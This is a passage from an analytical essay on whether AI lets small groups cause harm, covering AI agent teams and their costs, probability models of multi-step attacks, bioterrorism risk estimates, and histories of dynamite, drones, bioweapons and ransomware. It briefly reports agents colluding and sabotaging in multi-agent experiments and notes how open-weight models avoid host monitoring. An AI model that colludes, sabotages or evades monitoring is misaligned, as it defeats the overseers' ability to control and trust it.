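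Better models have since reduced the need for such expertise. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. They used a third as much model output as the first run and organised themselves through an ordinary shared database. But they began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first run, which made the task easier.

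Using agents instead of employees does not eliminate coordination problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of agents. Agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool with a clear input and output, but do worse as long-term peers with no hierarchy. Someone who replaces 20 employees with 20 agents may still have management problems, though agents, unlike employees, can be copied and restarted.

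### What such a project costs

The first Fermat run used about 6 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. At the price of $40 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those would cost about $240,000, and the rerun's would cost about $80,000. Both figures leave out the cost of the text that the agents read and the computers they ran on. The model available at the time of the first run was also more expensive.

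Few individuals could spend that much, but a small company or a profitable criminal gang could. Smaller projects cost far less. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic researchers also formalised a smaller theorem, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days with three personal subscriptions.

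Money still buys speed and scale. Martin found that a single shared machine could support only about 100 agents before it ran short of memory or processing power, so each agent in the 1,000-agent run had its own virtual machine. An organisation that can afford many such runs can try several approaches at once and discard the failures, while a small group may be able to afford only one.

Large groups can also take on larger projects with the same kind of tool. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how a company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The formal version has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as the first Fermat proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors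 in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, which is a small team for a project of this size but much larger than one person working alone.

Sharing faster scientific software reduces the advantage of a large computing budget. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that an earlier protein design project let the AI spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. The company then used AI to make more than 30 scientific models run about four times faster on average, and released the code for anyone to use. Faster software does less for people without a laboratory, although the company's related design competition offers laboratory testing as well as AI credits. Large organisations also keep the advantage of private data, because a small group can't get a competitor's records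 from a general model.

### Fewer recruits and fewer leaks

A group that plans harm has a further reason to stay small, since any member might confess, boast or inform the police. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of exposing the project before it is complete, independently of the others. A group of *n* people then keeps its secret with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 21% for 30 people and 86% for 3. If AI did the work of the other 27, the group of 3 would be about four times as likely to keep its secret as the group of 30.

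The real benefit to harmful groups could be larger, because recruiting is dangerous. People who refuse to join still learn about the plan, and some apparent recruits may be informers. If a group needs fewer people, those who remain are likely to be the most committed. A project that takes days instead of months also gives each member less time to change their mind.

But using AI can also expose a group to monitoring. A company that hosts a model can keep records of what its users ask for and look for signs of misuse. In the 1,000-agent Fermat run, one automated system checked every command before it ran and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. A group could avoid the host by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, but then it would need its own hardware or have to rent some, which leaves other records. With fewer people, the group would also lose colleagues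 who might have noticed a mistake, which could matter if AI users are worse at judging their own ideas, as the P&G experiment suggests.

None of the studies described here measured secrecy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues scored product proposals, Demirer and colleagues counted software, and the mathematicians had no reason to work in secret. A direct test would compare similar plots with and without AI, recording how many people each plot recruited and how the authorities discovered it. It would still miss groups that nobody discovered.

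## When does a gain in productivity become a gain in dangerous capability?

A group that uses AI to stay small and secret must still complete its project. Most of the economic studies measured how much AI improved people's performance at work they could already do, such as answering customers or writing proposals. A harmful project with several stages usually succeeds only if the group completes every stage, so a large gain at one stage may change the outcome a great deal or hardly at all.

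### A chain of steps

Suppose a project has *n* steps and a person completes step *i* with probability *pᵢ*. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at another any likelier, the chance of finishing is the product of the probabilities:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Someone with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five steps completes all five 7.8% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps, the person completes all five 17.5% of the time, which is 2.25 times as often but still means failing more than four times in five.

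Suppose that one of the steps AI doesn't help with has a 0.05 probability of success instead of 0.6. The same help then raises the chance of finishing from 0.65% to 1.5%. The ratio is still 2.25, but the absolute gain is less than 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 10 before. Even if AI made the other four steps certain, the person would finish only 5% of the time. The last row of the table shows the effect of AI helping with only the hard step.

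| Chain | What AI changes | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.6 | Two steps rise to 0.9 | 7.8% | 17.5% |
| Four steps at 0.6, one at 0.05 | Two easier steps rise to 0.9 | 0.65% | 1.5% |
| Four steps at 0.6, one at 0.05 | The hard step rises to 0.6 | 0.65% | 7.8% |

If a step has probability *p* of succeeding, making it certain multiplies the project's overall chance of success by 1/*p*. That is a factor of about 1.7 when *p* is 0.6 and 20 when *p* is 0.05. Very large gains therefore have to come from the bottleneck, the step most likely to fail.

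Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) builds a theory of production on the same arithmetic. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. In Kremer's model, a firm's output depends on the product of its workers' quality at every task, so halving quality at two tasks cuts output by 75%. Small differences in skill also compound. A worker who gets each of 20 tasks right 95% of the time completes all 20 without a mistake 36% of the time, while one who gets each right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time.

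In this model, better work at one task is worth more to a firm that does the other tasks well. AI can therefore narrow the skill gap on one task while widening the gap on the whole project. Suppose a specialist has a 0.9 chance of success at each of a project's five steps, and a beginner has a 0.3 chance at each. AI raises the beginner to 0.9 on one step and the specialist to 0.95. The gap on that step almost disappears, so an experiment that measured only that step would show strong skill levelling. But the specialist's chance of finishing the project rises from 59% to 62%, while the beginner's rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. The gap between them has grown, even though the beginner's chance has tripled.

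### Retries, ways round and linked steps

Attackers can sometimes make up for poor quality with repetition, whereas Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Someone who tries a step with a 5% chance of success 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and the person can see each failure and recover from it. If a mistake stays hidden until the end, the person must repeat the whole project. Twenty runs of the chain with a 1.5% chance of success give only a 25% chance of at least one success, and take far more work.

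Checks between steps therefore matter. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was good enough. An AI that spots mistakes early could help a beginner even if it didn't prevent them.

Retries also take time, and people give up. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that of would-be attackers who put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The estimate draws on past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. It implies that an AI that helps only people willing to work for a year or more would add few successes. AI could add more by shortening each attempt, so that people can make more attempts before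 giving up.

A hard step matters less if attackers can get around it. Kremer recounts that when McDonald's opened in Russia, it could not buy good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import any, so it arranged its own production. An attacker might buy a missing component, recruit someone who has the skill, or choose a different method. Suppose the person in the chain with the 0.05 step has an alternative that works half the time when the first approach fails. The chance of passing that step rises to 0.525, and the chance of finishing rises from 1.5% to 15%. Anyone who argues that a bottleneck protects the public needs to show that attackers have no practical way to avoid it.

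The least realistic assumption in the chain is that the steps are independent. If 60% of people could complete all five steps and the other 40% could complete none, the pass rate at each step would still be 0.6, but 60% of people would finish instead of 7.8%. Someone with the ability and persistence to pass one step is more likely to pass the others. Righetti accounts for this by assuming that people who master the laboratory work are better than average at the rest of an attack, unless they succeeded mostly by luck. Multiplying average pass rates from separate experiments can therefore understate how many people would finish. Retries are also less useful than they would be if attempts were independent, because someone who fails for lack of skill will probably fail again.

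### How many people try

For a whole population, leaving aside how much damage each success does,

expected successes = number of people × share who try × chance that each succeeds

Suppose that 10,000 experts would succeed in 10% of attempts and 10 million novices in 0.01%, and that one person in 100,000 in each group tries each year. Each group would then average one success per century.

| | Experts, successes per year | Novices, successes per year |
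|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Experts' chance doubles, novices' rises 1.4-fold | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Experts' chance doubles, novices' rises to 1% | 0.020 | 1.000 |

With the modest gain, most of the added danger comes from experts. With the large one, novices produce a success every year, although each is still only a tenth as likely to succeed as an expert was before AI. Even if novices were only a tenth as willing to try as experts, they would produce five times as many successes.

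The jump to 1% is a hundredfold gain, and AI could not produce it by improving steps that novices already complete more often than not. Raising the success rate on two steps from 0.6 to 1 multiplies the chance of finishing by less than three. AI would have to remove one very hard step or several fairly hard ones.

Righetti applied a longer version of this formula to people who might make a virus, alone or in a very small group, to start an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with enough money by their chance of laboratory success, their chance of carrying out the rest of the attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows and the deaths it would cause. The AI scenario is hypothetical and assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to complete the laboratory work, and that developers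 add no new safeguards.

| | People | Laboratory success, before and with AI | Would try each year, per million people, before and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

The number of people capable of such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Multiplying out his central estimates shows that biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk before AI and about 20% with AI, when STEM graduates account for about 60%.

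These numbers are mostly judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to nearly 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The finding that the main source of risk moves from experts to graduates depends heavily on the assumed 10-point gain in the laboratory. If AI gave graduates only a one-point gain, PhDs would remain the largest source.

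### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Righetti built partly on a more abstract model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. In *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020), they asked whether the many people with few resources or the handful of powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor must pass a series of independent steps to get from intent to a biological event. Power (roughly, resources and ability) follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

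The outcome depends on whether there are enough weak actors to make up for their lower chance of success at each step. The table shows how quickly this can change in a simplified case with two kinds of actor. It gives the expected number of successes if everyone tries once.

| Number of steps | 1 million weak actors, 20% chance per step | 100 strong actors, 90% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 35 |
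| 6 | 64 | 53 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 73 |

Sandberg and Nelson concluded that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They also found that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls, and that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most.

The model contains no data on real attackers, so these conclusions follow only from its assumptions. The first conclusion is about who would be to blame if an event happened, so it doesn't show whether individuals are becoming more dangerous.

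*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) applied this kind of chain to AI, which can change the chance of passing a step or the consequences of an attack. An AI agent that reliably handled several steps by itself would, in effect, shorten the chain for its user, while advice that slightly improved every step would not. Shortening it would help weak actors most, because strong ones already pass most steps.

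Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step excludes weak actors, at least for global disasters. He says nobody can use a truly new organism's design to calculate how it will spread, so its maker would need slow, expensive tests under realistic conditions. He thinks neither more computing power nor a smarter AI can replace the data from these tests. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, but he derives the figure from theory, not measurement. His argument is also limited to new organisms with the worst consequences, while Righetti's estimates concern known viruses and count any epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, so both could be right.

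Nelson has continued to warn against concentrating on individuals. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and the former US defence official Rebecca Hersman say that work on AI and biology focuses too much on the lone virus-maker and neglects states and terrorist groups. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that most of the catastrophic risk comes from non-state actors. It reasons that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would use it if it became widely available.

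### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case of a destructive technology that is easy to use. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing individual wrongdoing and at governing themselves globally.

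In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics allows people to build a nuclear weapon from common materials. In a population of billions, a few people would want to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment would not deter all of them, and a few successes would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Reducing the number of people willing to attempt an attack might not help much if the attack is easy. Suppose that 1 person in 10 million is willing, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or 99.97%. Halving the number of willing people lowers it only to 98.2%, so society has to stop almost all of them to make the risk small. If the attack is hard and each person's chance is 0.001%, the yearly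 risk is about 0.8% and falls roughly in proportion to the number of willing people, so halving that number halves the risk.

Bostrom did not claim that the world is already vulnerable in this way. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of high estimates of existential risk, quotes a related argument about biotechnology by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord says that as a technology spreads, the pool of people who can use it may grow thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include someone with the very rare wish to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Risk grows as fast as the pool only if the newcomers are about as likely to want a catastrophe as the people who had access before. If Righetti is right that they are less willing, risk grows more slowly.

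### Willingness, competence and adaptation

The most common objection is that almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe. Righetti notes that the United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and that wanting to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers is much rarer than wanting to kill one person. He estimates that about 1 in 3 million biology PhDs would try to make a virus in a given year, compared with 1 in 100 million people in the general population. Many violent groups also have supporters they don't want to harm. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* explains that groups with narrower political goals may avoid a disease that could spread to their own side.

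Few people intend to cause mass death, which substantially lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but such intent is very hard to measure. Public records miss plots that people abandoned or police quietly stopped. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of plots involving one poison in the United States was more than 30 times the public count. People who would like to cause mass death but see no way to do it may leave no trace. Intent could also increase if success seemed more likely, so Righetti doubles the share of non-experts who would try in his AI scenario.

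Amodei and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk* both raise a second objection, that people willing to cause harm are seldom competent. The population formula should therefore use the chance of success among people who would try. If novices in general succeed 1% of the time but those with violent intentions succeed 0.1% of the time, using the general figure overstates the danger tenfold. Most experiments recruit students or professionals, who may be more patient and better organised than the people of concern.

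Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise that people willing to cause harm now lack. It will help them less if they also lack discipline or judgement, at least until agents can do most of the work without close supervision.

Society may also adapt. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups' ability to do damage is growing. He has not seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or any other means. He also warns that designing policy around extreme, unlikely cases may turn out badly, much as extreme court cases can lead to bad law.

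Hanson's demand for data is reasonable for harms that occur often. It is less useful for catastrophes that have never happened, since there would be no data until after the first one. Defenders can also add steps to the chain an attack requires or make existing ones harder. Lowering the chance of completing one step from 0.6 to 0.06 cuts the overall chance of success to a tenth of what it was, however good attackers are at the other steps, provided they find no way around it. But defenders usually need experience to adapt. Banks learn from thousands of frauds a day, while governments might have no practice with a new kind of mass attack before it happened.

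### Many small harms and a few catastrophes

Average uplift is most informative when there are many attempts and each does limited damage. Suppose 100,000 fraudsters each cheat 10 people a year, and AI makes them 20% more productive. If defences stay the same, the number of victims rises from 1 million to 1.2 million a year. Luck largely averages out over that many attempts, so the average gain in an experiment is a fair guide if its participants resemble real fraudsters. Saving time also increases harm directly, because fraudsters can use the extra hours to contact more people.

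The risk of a rare catastrophe may depend more on exceptional people than on average ones. An AI that raises beginners' average chance of success by one percentage point may have helped everyone slightly, or it may have made success certain for 1 person in 100 and done nothing for the rest. If the people who try are mostly the most capable and persistent, the second possibility is much more dangerous.

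Much of the expected harm from epidemics also comes from events so rare that nobody can estimate their probability well. Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll of an epidemic, most of them between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Small experiments can miss an increase in novices' chance of success that would make attacks far more frequent. In the invented population of 10 million novices, a rise from 0.01% to 1% turned one expected attack per century into one per year. But if researchers gave AI to 100 novices whose true chance of success was 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none succeeded.

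## Did earlier technologies empower small violent groups?

Robin Hanson asked for data on whether small groups are becoming more destructive, and historians can supply some of it. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, spent ten years collecting such data for *Power to the People* (2020), a study of how violent groups adopted dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle and recent digital tools. Other scholars argue that a group's organisation limits it far more than its tools do.

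### Dynamite, rifles and drones

Cronin distinguishes open technologies, which anyone can buy, alter and pass on, from closed ones such as nuclear weapons, which states keep to themselves. She finds that violent groups seldom use the most advanced technology. They usually find an unexpected use for something already common. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) lists the features that Cronin says attract these groups. They favor technology that is accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. Such technology spreads further if it works in many settings, combines well with other new technologies, has symbolic appeal and can be used in ways its makers did not foresee.

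Dynamite had nearly all of these features. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 as a safer explosive for industry. Armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and dynamite was unsuitable for that, so revolutionaries learned to use small bombs before soldiers did. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories, but imitators brought out as many as 125 varieties, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book with her reply. Governments were slow to restrict dynamite because mines and railways depended on it.

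Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits her view that attacks are more common where explosives are easier to get. But the factories served mines, railways and industrial cities, where labour conflict was also most intense, so we can't tell from this pattern how many bombings easy supply caused.

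Hammes reports that bombings fell in Europe after governments regulated dynamite, but continued in the United States, which did not regulate it, until the country dealt with the social causes. If that is right, motive mattered as well as supply. Anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Other people used bombs too, but very few of the people who could have obtained dynamite ever attacked anyone with it.

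The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov secret for years after adopting it in the late 1940s. It then supplied the rifle to its allies and let them manufacture it, and the weapon spread to rebels around the world. Cronin cites data showing that rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She thinks the rifle was one important reason for the increase, among several. Colonial empires were also collapsing after 1950, and the superpowers were arming and training rebels, so the rifle's share of the increase is unknown. Her claim that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year is weakly supported, since its source is a 2006 newspaper article.

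Cheap drones are a more recent case. Hammes recounts that in 2017 Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours, using both commercial and homemade aircraft, and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving.

Islamic State had thousands of members, and so did the organisations that most rebels with Kalashnikovs belonged to. Only dynamite gave much new power to individuals and tiny cells. The political scientist Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that Cronin neglects how the same technologies help states do harm. She also says that the features that make a technology useful to terrorists make it useful to everyone else.

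### The organisation behind the weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, asks why most terrorist groups fail to copy a tactic that plainly works. According to his adoption-capacity theory, groups are held back by a new method's financial intensity (the money and other resources it requires) and by their own lack of organisational capital (the ability to change their training, recruitment and habits).

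Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), tested the theory on suicide bombing, which takes little money but is hard for an organisation to adopt. A group must persuade members to die, justify their deaths to its supporters, and retrain people who had been taught to avoid capture. Suicide attacks made up 3% of terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost 48% of the deaths. Yet several leading groups founded before the 1980s, including the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt the tactic in the years after it appeared. The Colombian rebel group FARC reportedly tried to adopt it and failed.

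Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and willing members but still needed outside training. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite the groups' religious differences.

Horowitz also ran a statistical test on 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones, which he expected to be less set in their ways, were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute this result in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They point out that he measured each group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old. Also, 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, so they may have formed intending to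 use it.

The Gillis also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, since groups have more reason to use suicide attacks against an armoured enemy. In seven of their nine models, the effect of organisation was then too weak to distinguish from chance. This undermines Horowitz's statistical test, but it does not explain why al-Qaeda needed teachers.

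Gilli and Gilli (2016) agree with Horowitz that organisation limits drone warfare. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, they argued that advanced military drones are of little use without the industry to build them, the communications and bases to support them, and people with experience of coordinating them. They concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power between countries.

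### Drones since 2022

Small drones have since spread much as Cronin expected. In *What's driving conflict today* (2025), the conflict monitor ACLED counts 469 insurgent groups, militias, gangs and cartels that attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since its 2021 coup. In Colombia, according to The Guardian, ACLED recorded a rise in drone attacks from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted a rise from 61 to 333.

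Lawfare reports that Islamic State's branch in the Sahel killed 64 soldiers in Niger in May 2025, in an attack that used drones. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali have filmed themselves attacking the army's Russian allies with small explosive drones like those common in Ukraine.

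The Gillis were writing about states and expensive aircraft, so insurgents' use of hobby drones doesn't refute them. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage, and that African governments will need several layers of defence. This undercuts a bolder claim in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), which argued that the spread of drones was unlikely to have lasting effects on international stability because rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time.

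Horowitz's theory better explains which groups use drones most. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) say in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, where Hamas and the Houthis operate. Both are large organisations that Iran has armed and trained. Groups also seem to learn from people who already have experience, as al-Qaeda did from Hezbollah. After an attack on the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, ACLED analyst Serwat noticed that militants in a propaganda video spoke a language more common around Lake Chad. He took this as a sign that experienced drone operators from another Islamic State branch may have helped.

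A commercial drone therefore seems to help much more with a first attack than with a sustained campaign. Government forces also took part in 74% of the violent events ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. Armed groups can do more with drones than without them, but that doesn't mean they are gaining power relative to governments.

### Expertise, money and access

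Weapons that can kill thousands at once require much more knowledge than a rifle or a drone. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that programmes were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, and of the management needed to build and share it. Materials, equipment and published science are therefore not enough to make such a weapon, contrary to common belief. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that poor organisation and management constrained Aum and the smaller state programmes in the same way as the large ones.

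Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists suggest that learning to make bioweapons was slow. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute whose leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Former American weapons scientists told her they had needed about two decades. She also says that skill with one disease agent transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails and switches agents largely has to start again. A former Soviet scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make a weapon from anthrax, but he changed his mind after talking through the stages one by one.

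Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, describe how covert programmes chose people for loyalty over competence and organised work to avoid detection rather than to get results.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book in that discussion, mostly agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley but says she never makes clear what counts as success. This matters because an army wants a weapon that is precise and predictable and spares its own troops, while someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need any of that. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote in her book defines success as a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. She says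 the leak was an accident, and that an agent is not a weapon until someone can reliably spread it. Hymans is right that terrorists can accept cruder results than an army would, but the leak came from a large state plant, so it is weak evidence of what a small group could make.

The Nth Country Experiment is often cited as evidence that published knowledge is enough to design a nuclear bomb. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began it in 1964 to find out whether a country with few resources could produce a design. The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and allowed them to use only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced designers told them what the result would have been. By 1967 the physicists had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

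The experiment showed that a few well-trained people could complete the design stage without access to secrets. The physicists did not have to build anything or obtain nuclear material, which remains the main obstacle for any small group. They were also far from novices and had expert feedback on every test they proposed. An outside group in the 1960s could not have obtained that feedback, which is the part of the experiment most like consulting an AI.

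Hardly any other terrorist group has had the resources of Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and an estimated fortune of hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died. Its chemical attacks, using sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, killed 22 people, just over a quarter of the number that one man with a lorry killed in Nice in 2016.

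Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Aum's resources and undisturbed working conditions made it more like a state than like most terrorist groups. Her account implies that smaller groups, with fewer resources and less freedom to work undisturbed, should do worse. But a single group is weak evidence for a general rule, and better-managed scientists might have succeeded with the same budget.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had spent about twenty years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later said the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person carried out an attack that Aum could not, using training, equipment and material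 that a state had provided. The case shows how dangerous a lone expert with access can be, but it provides little evidence of what an outsider could do.

Public warnings may have influenced what terrorists attempt. Eden and colleagues repeat a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying such weapons were easy to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that American talk of easy bioweapons was a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

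### Do larger groups kill more people?

If organisation matters as much as Horowitz and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley say, larger groups should be deadlier. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer tested this in *The Nature of the Beast* (2008), using records of 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005. Only 68 of them killed ten or more people. Larger groups killed more, as did groups that held territory, had many allies or followed certain religious ideologies. State sponsorship and a group's age made no clear difference. Asal and Rethemeyer think larger groups benefit from having more members with more varied experience.

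In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (2012), Aaron Clauset and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch studied terrorist groups over the four decades from 1968. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. A very deadly attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a large one.

A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 1 attack in 200 kills more than 50 people, whatever the size of the group. A large group that attacks 40 times a year would then cause such a disaster about once every five years, while a small group that attacks twice a year would cause one about once a century. Twenty of these small groups would together cause as many of these disasters as the large one. If AI let small groups attack more often, the number of disasters they cause would rise in proportion, even if no single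 attack became deadlier.

Lone attackers may follow a different pattern. Brian Phillips, in *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2017), compared them with organisations in 15 developed countries. Attacks by organisations were generally deadlier, but in the United States attacks by lone attackers were deadlier. He suggests that strong policing there makes it hard to organise a group without being discovered, which gives people who act alone an advantage. This supports the earlier argument that a group gains something by staying small, even without new technology.

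These studies can't test whether a small group could carry out an attack of a kind that has never succeeded. Most of the attacks they count also involved guns and bombs, which require little specialist knowledge. Aum's failure suggests that size and money are not enough when an attack does require it.

### Skill for rent

People who used dynamite or drones still had to learn how, or find someone who knew. By about 2010, computer criminals could instead rent ready-made attack kits from programmers and use them without understanding how they worked. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, later became a similar business. In ransomware as a service, developers write the software, run the payment site and often help with negotiations. Their customers, known as affiliates, break into the victims' networks and keep most of the ransom.

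This arrangement let small crews do more damage than most could have done alone. In May 2021, criminals using a service called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Many of those who rented the tool, however, appear to have made no money from it. LockBit was the most widely used of these services for several years. When Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found records of 194 affiliates, many of whom had paid to join. According to the NCA, 119 of them had negotiated with a victim, but 39 of those appeared never to have received a payment. That leaves 80 affiliates, or about 41%, who appear to have made any money.

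Many people who used ransomware as a service failed to profit, probably in part because they had to find their own way into a victim's network or buy access from another criminal. The service supplied nearly everything else. Attacks that earned nothing could still do harm, because a victim who refuses to pay may still have lost files and weeks of work. Ransomware as a service therefore raised both the number of attackers and the harm they did.

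Depending on a supplier is also risky. The 2024 seizure exposed LockBit's affiliates at once because they had relied on the same servers. LockBit returned within days, but on a smaller scale.

### Advice and labour

The table compares what these technologies supply with what AI supplies.

| | What the user gets | What the user still needs | Can the supplier cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Explosive force | A plan, and a way to reach the target | No |
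| Kalashnikov | Firepower | Fighters and ammunition | No |
| Commercial drone | Reach and surveillance | Operators, and support for a long campaign | Sometimes |
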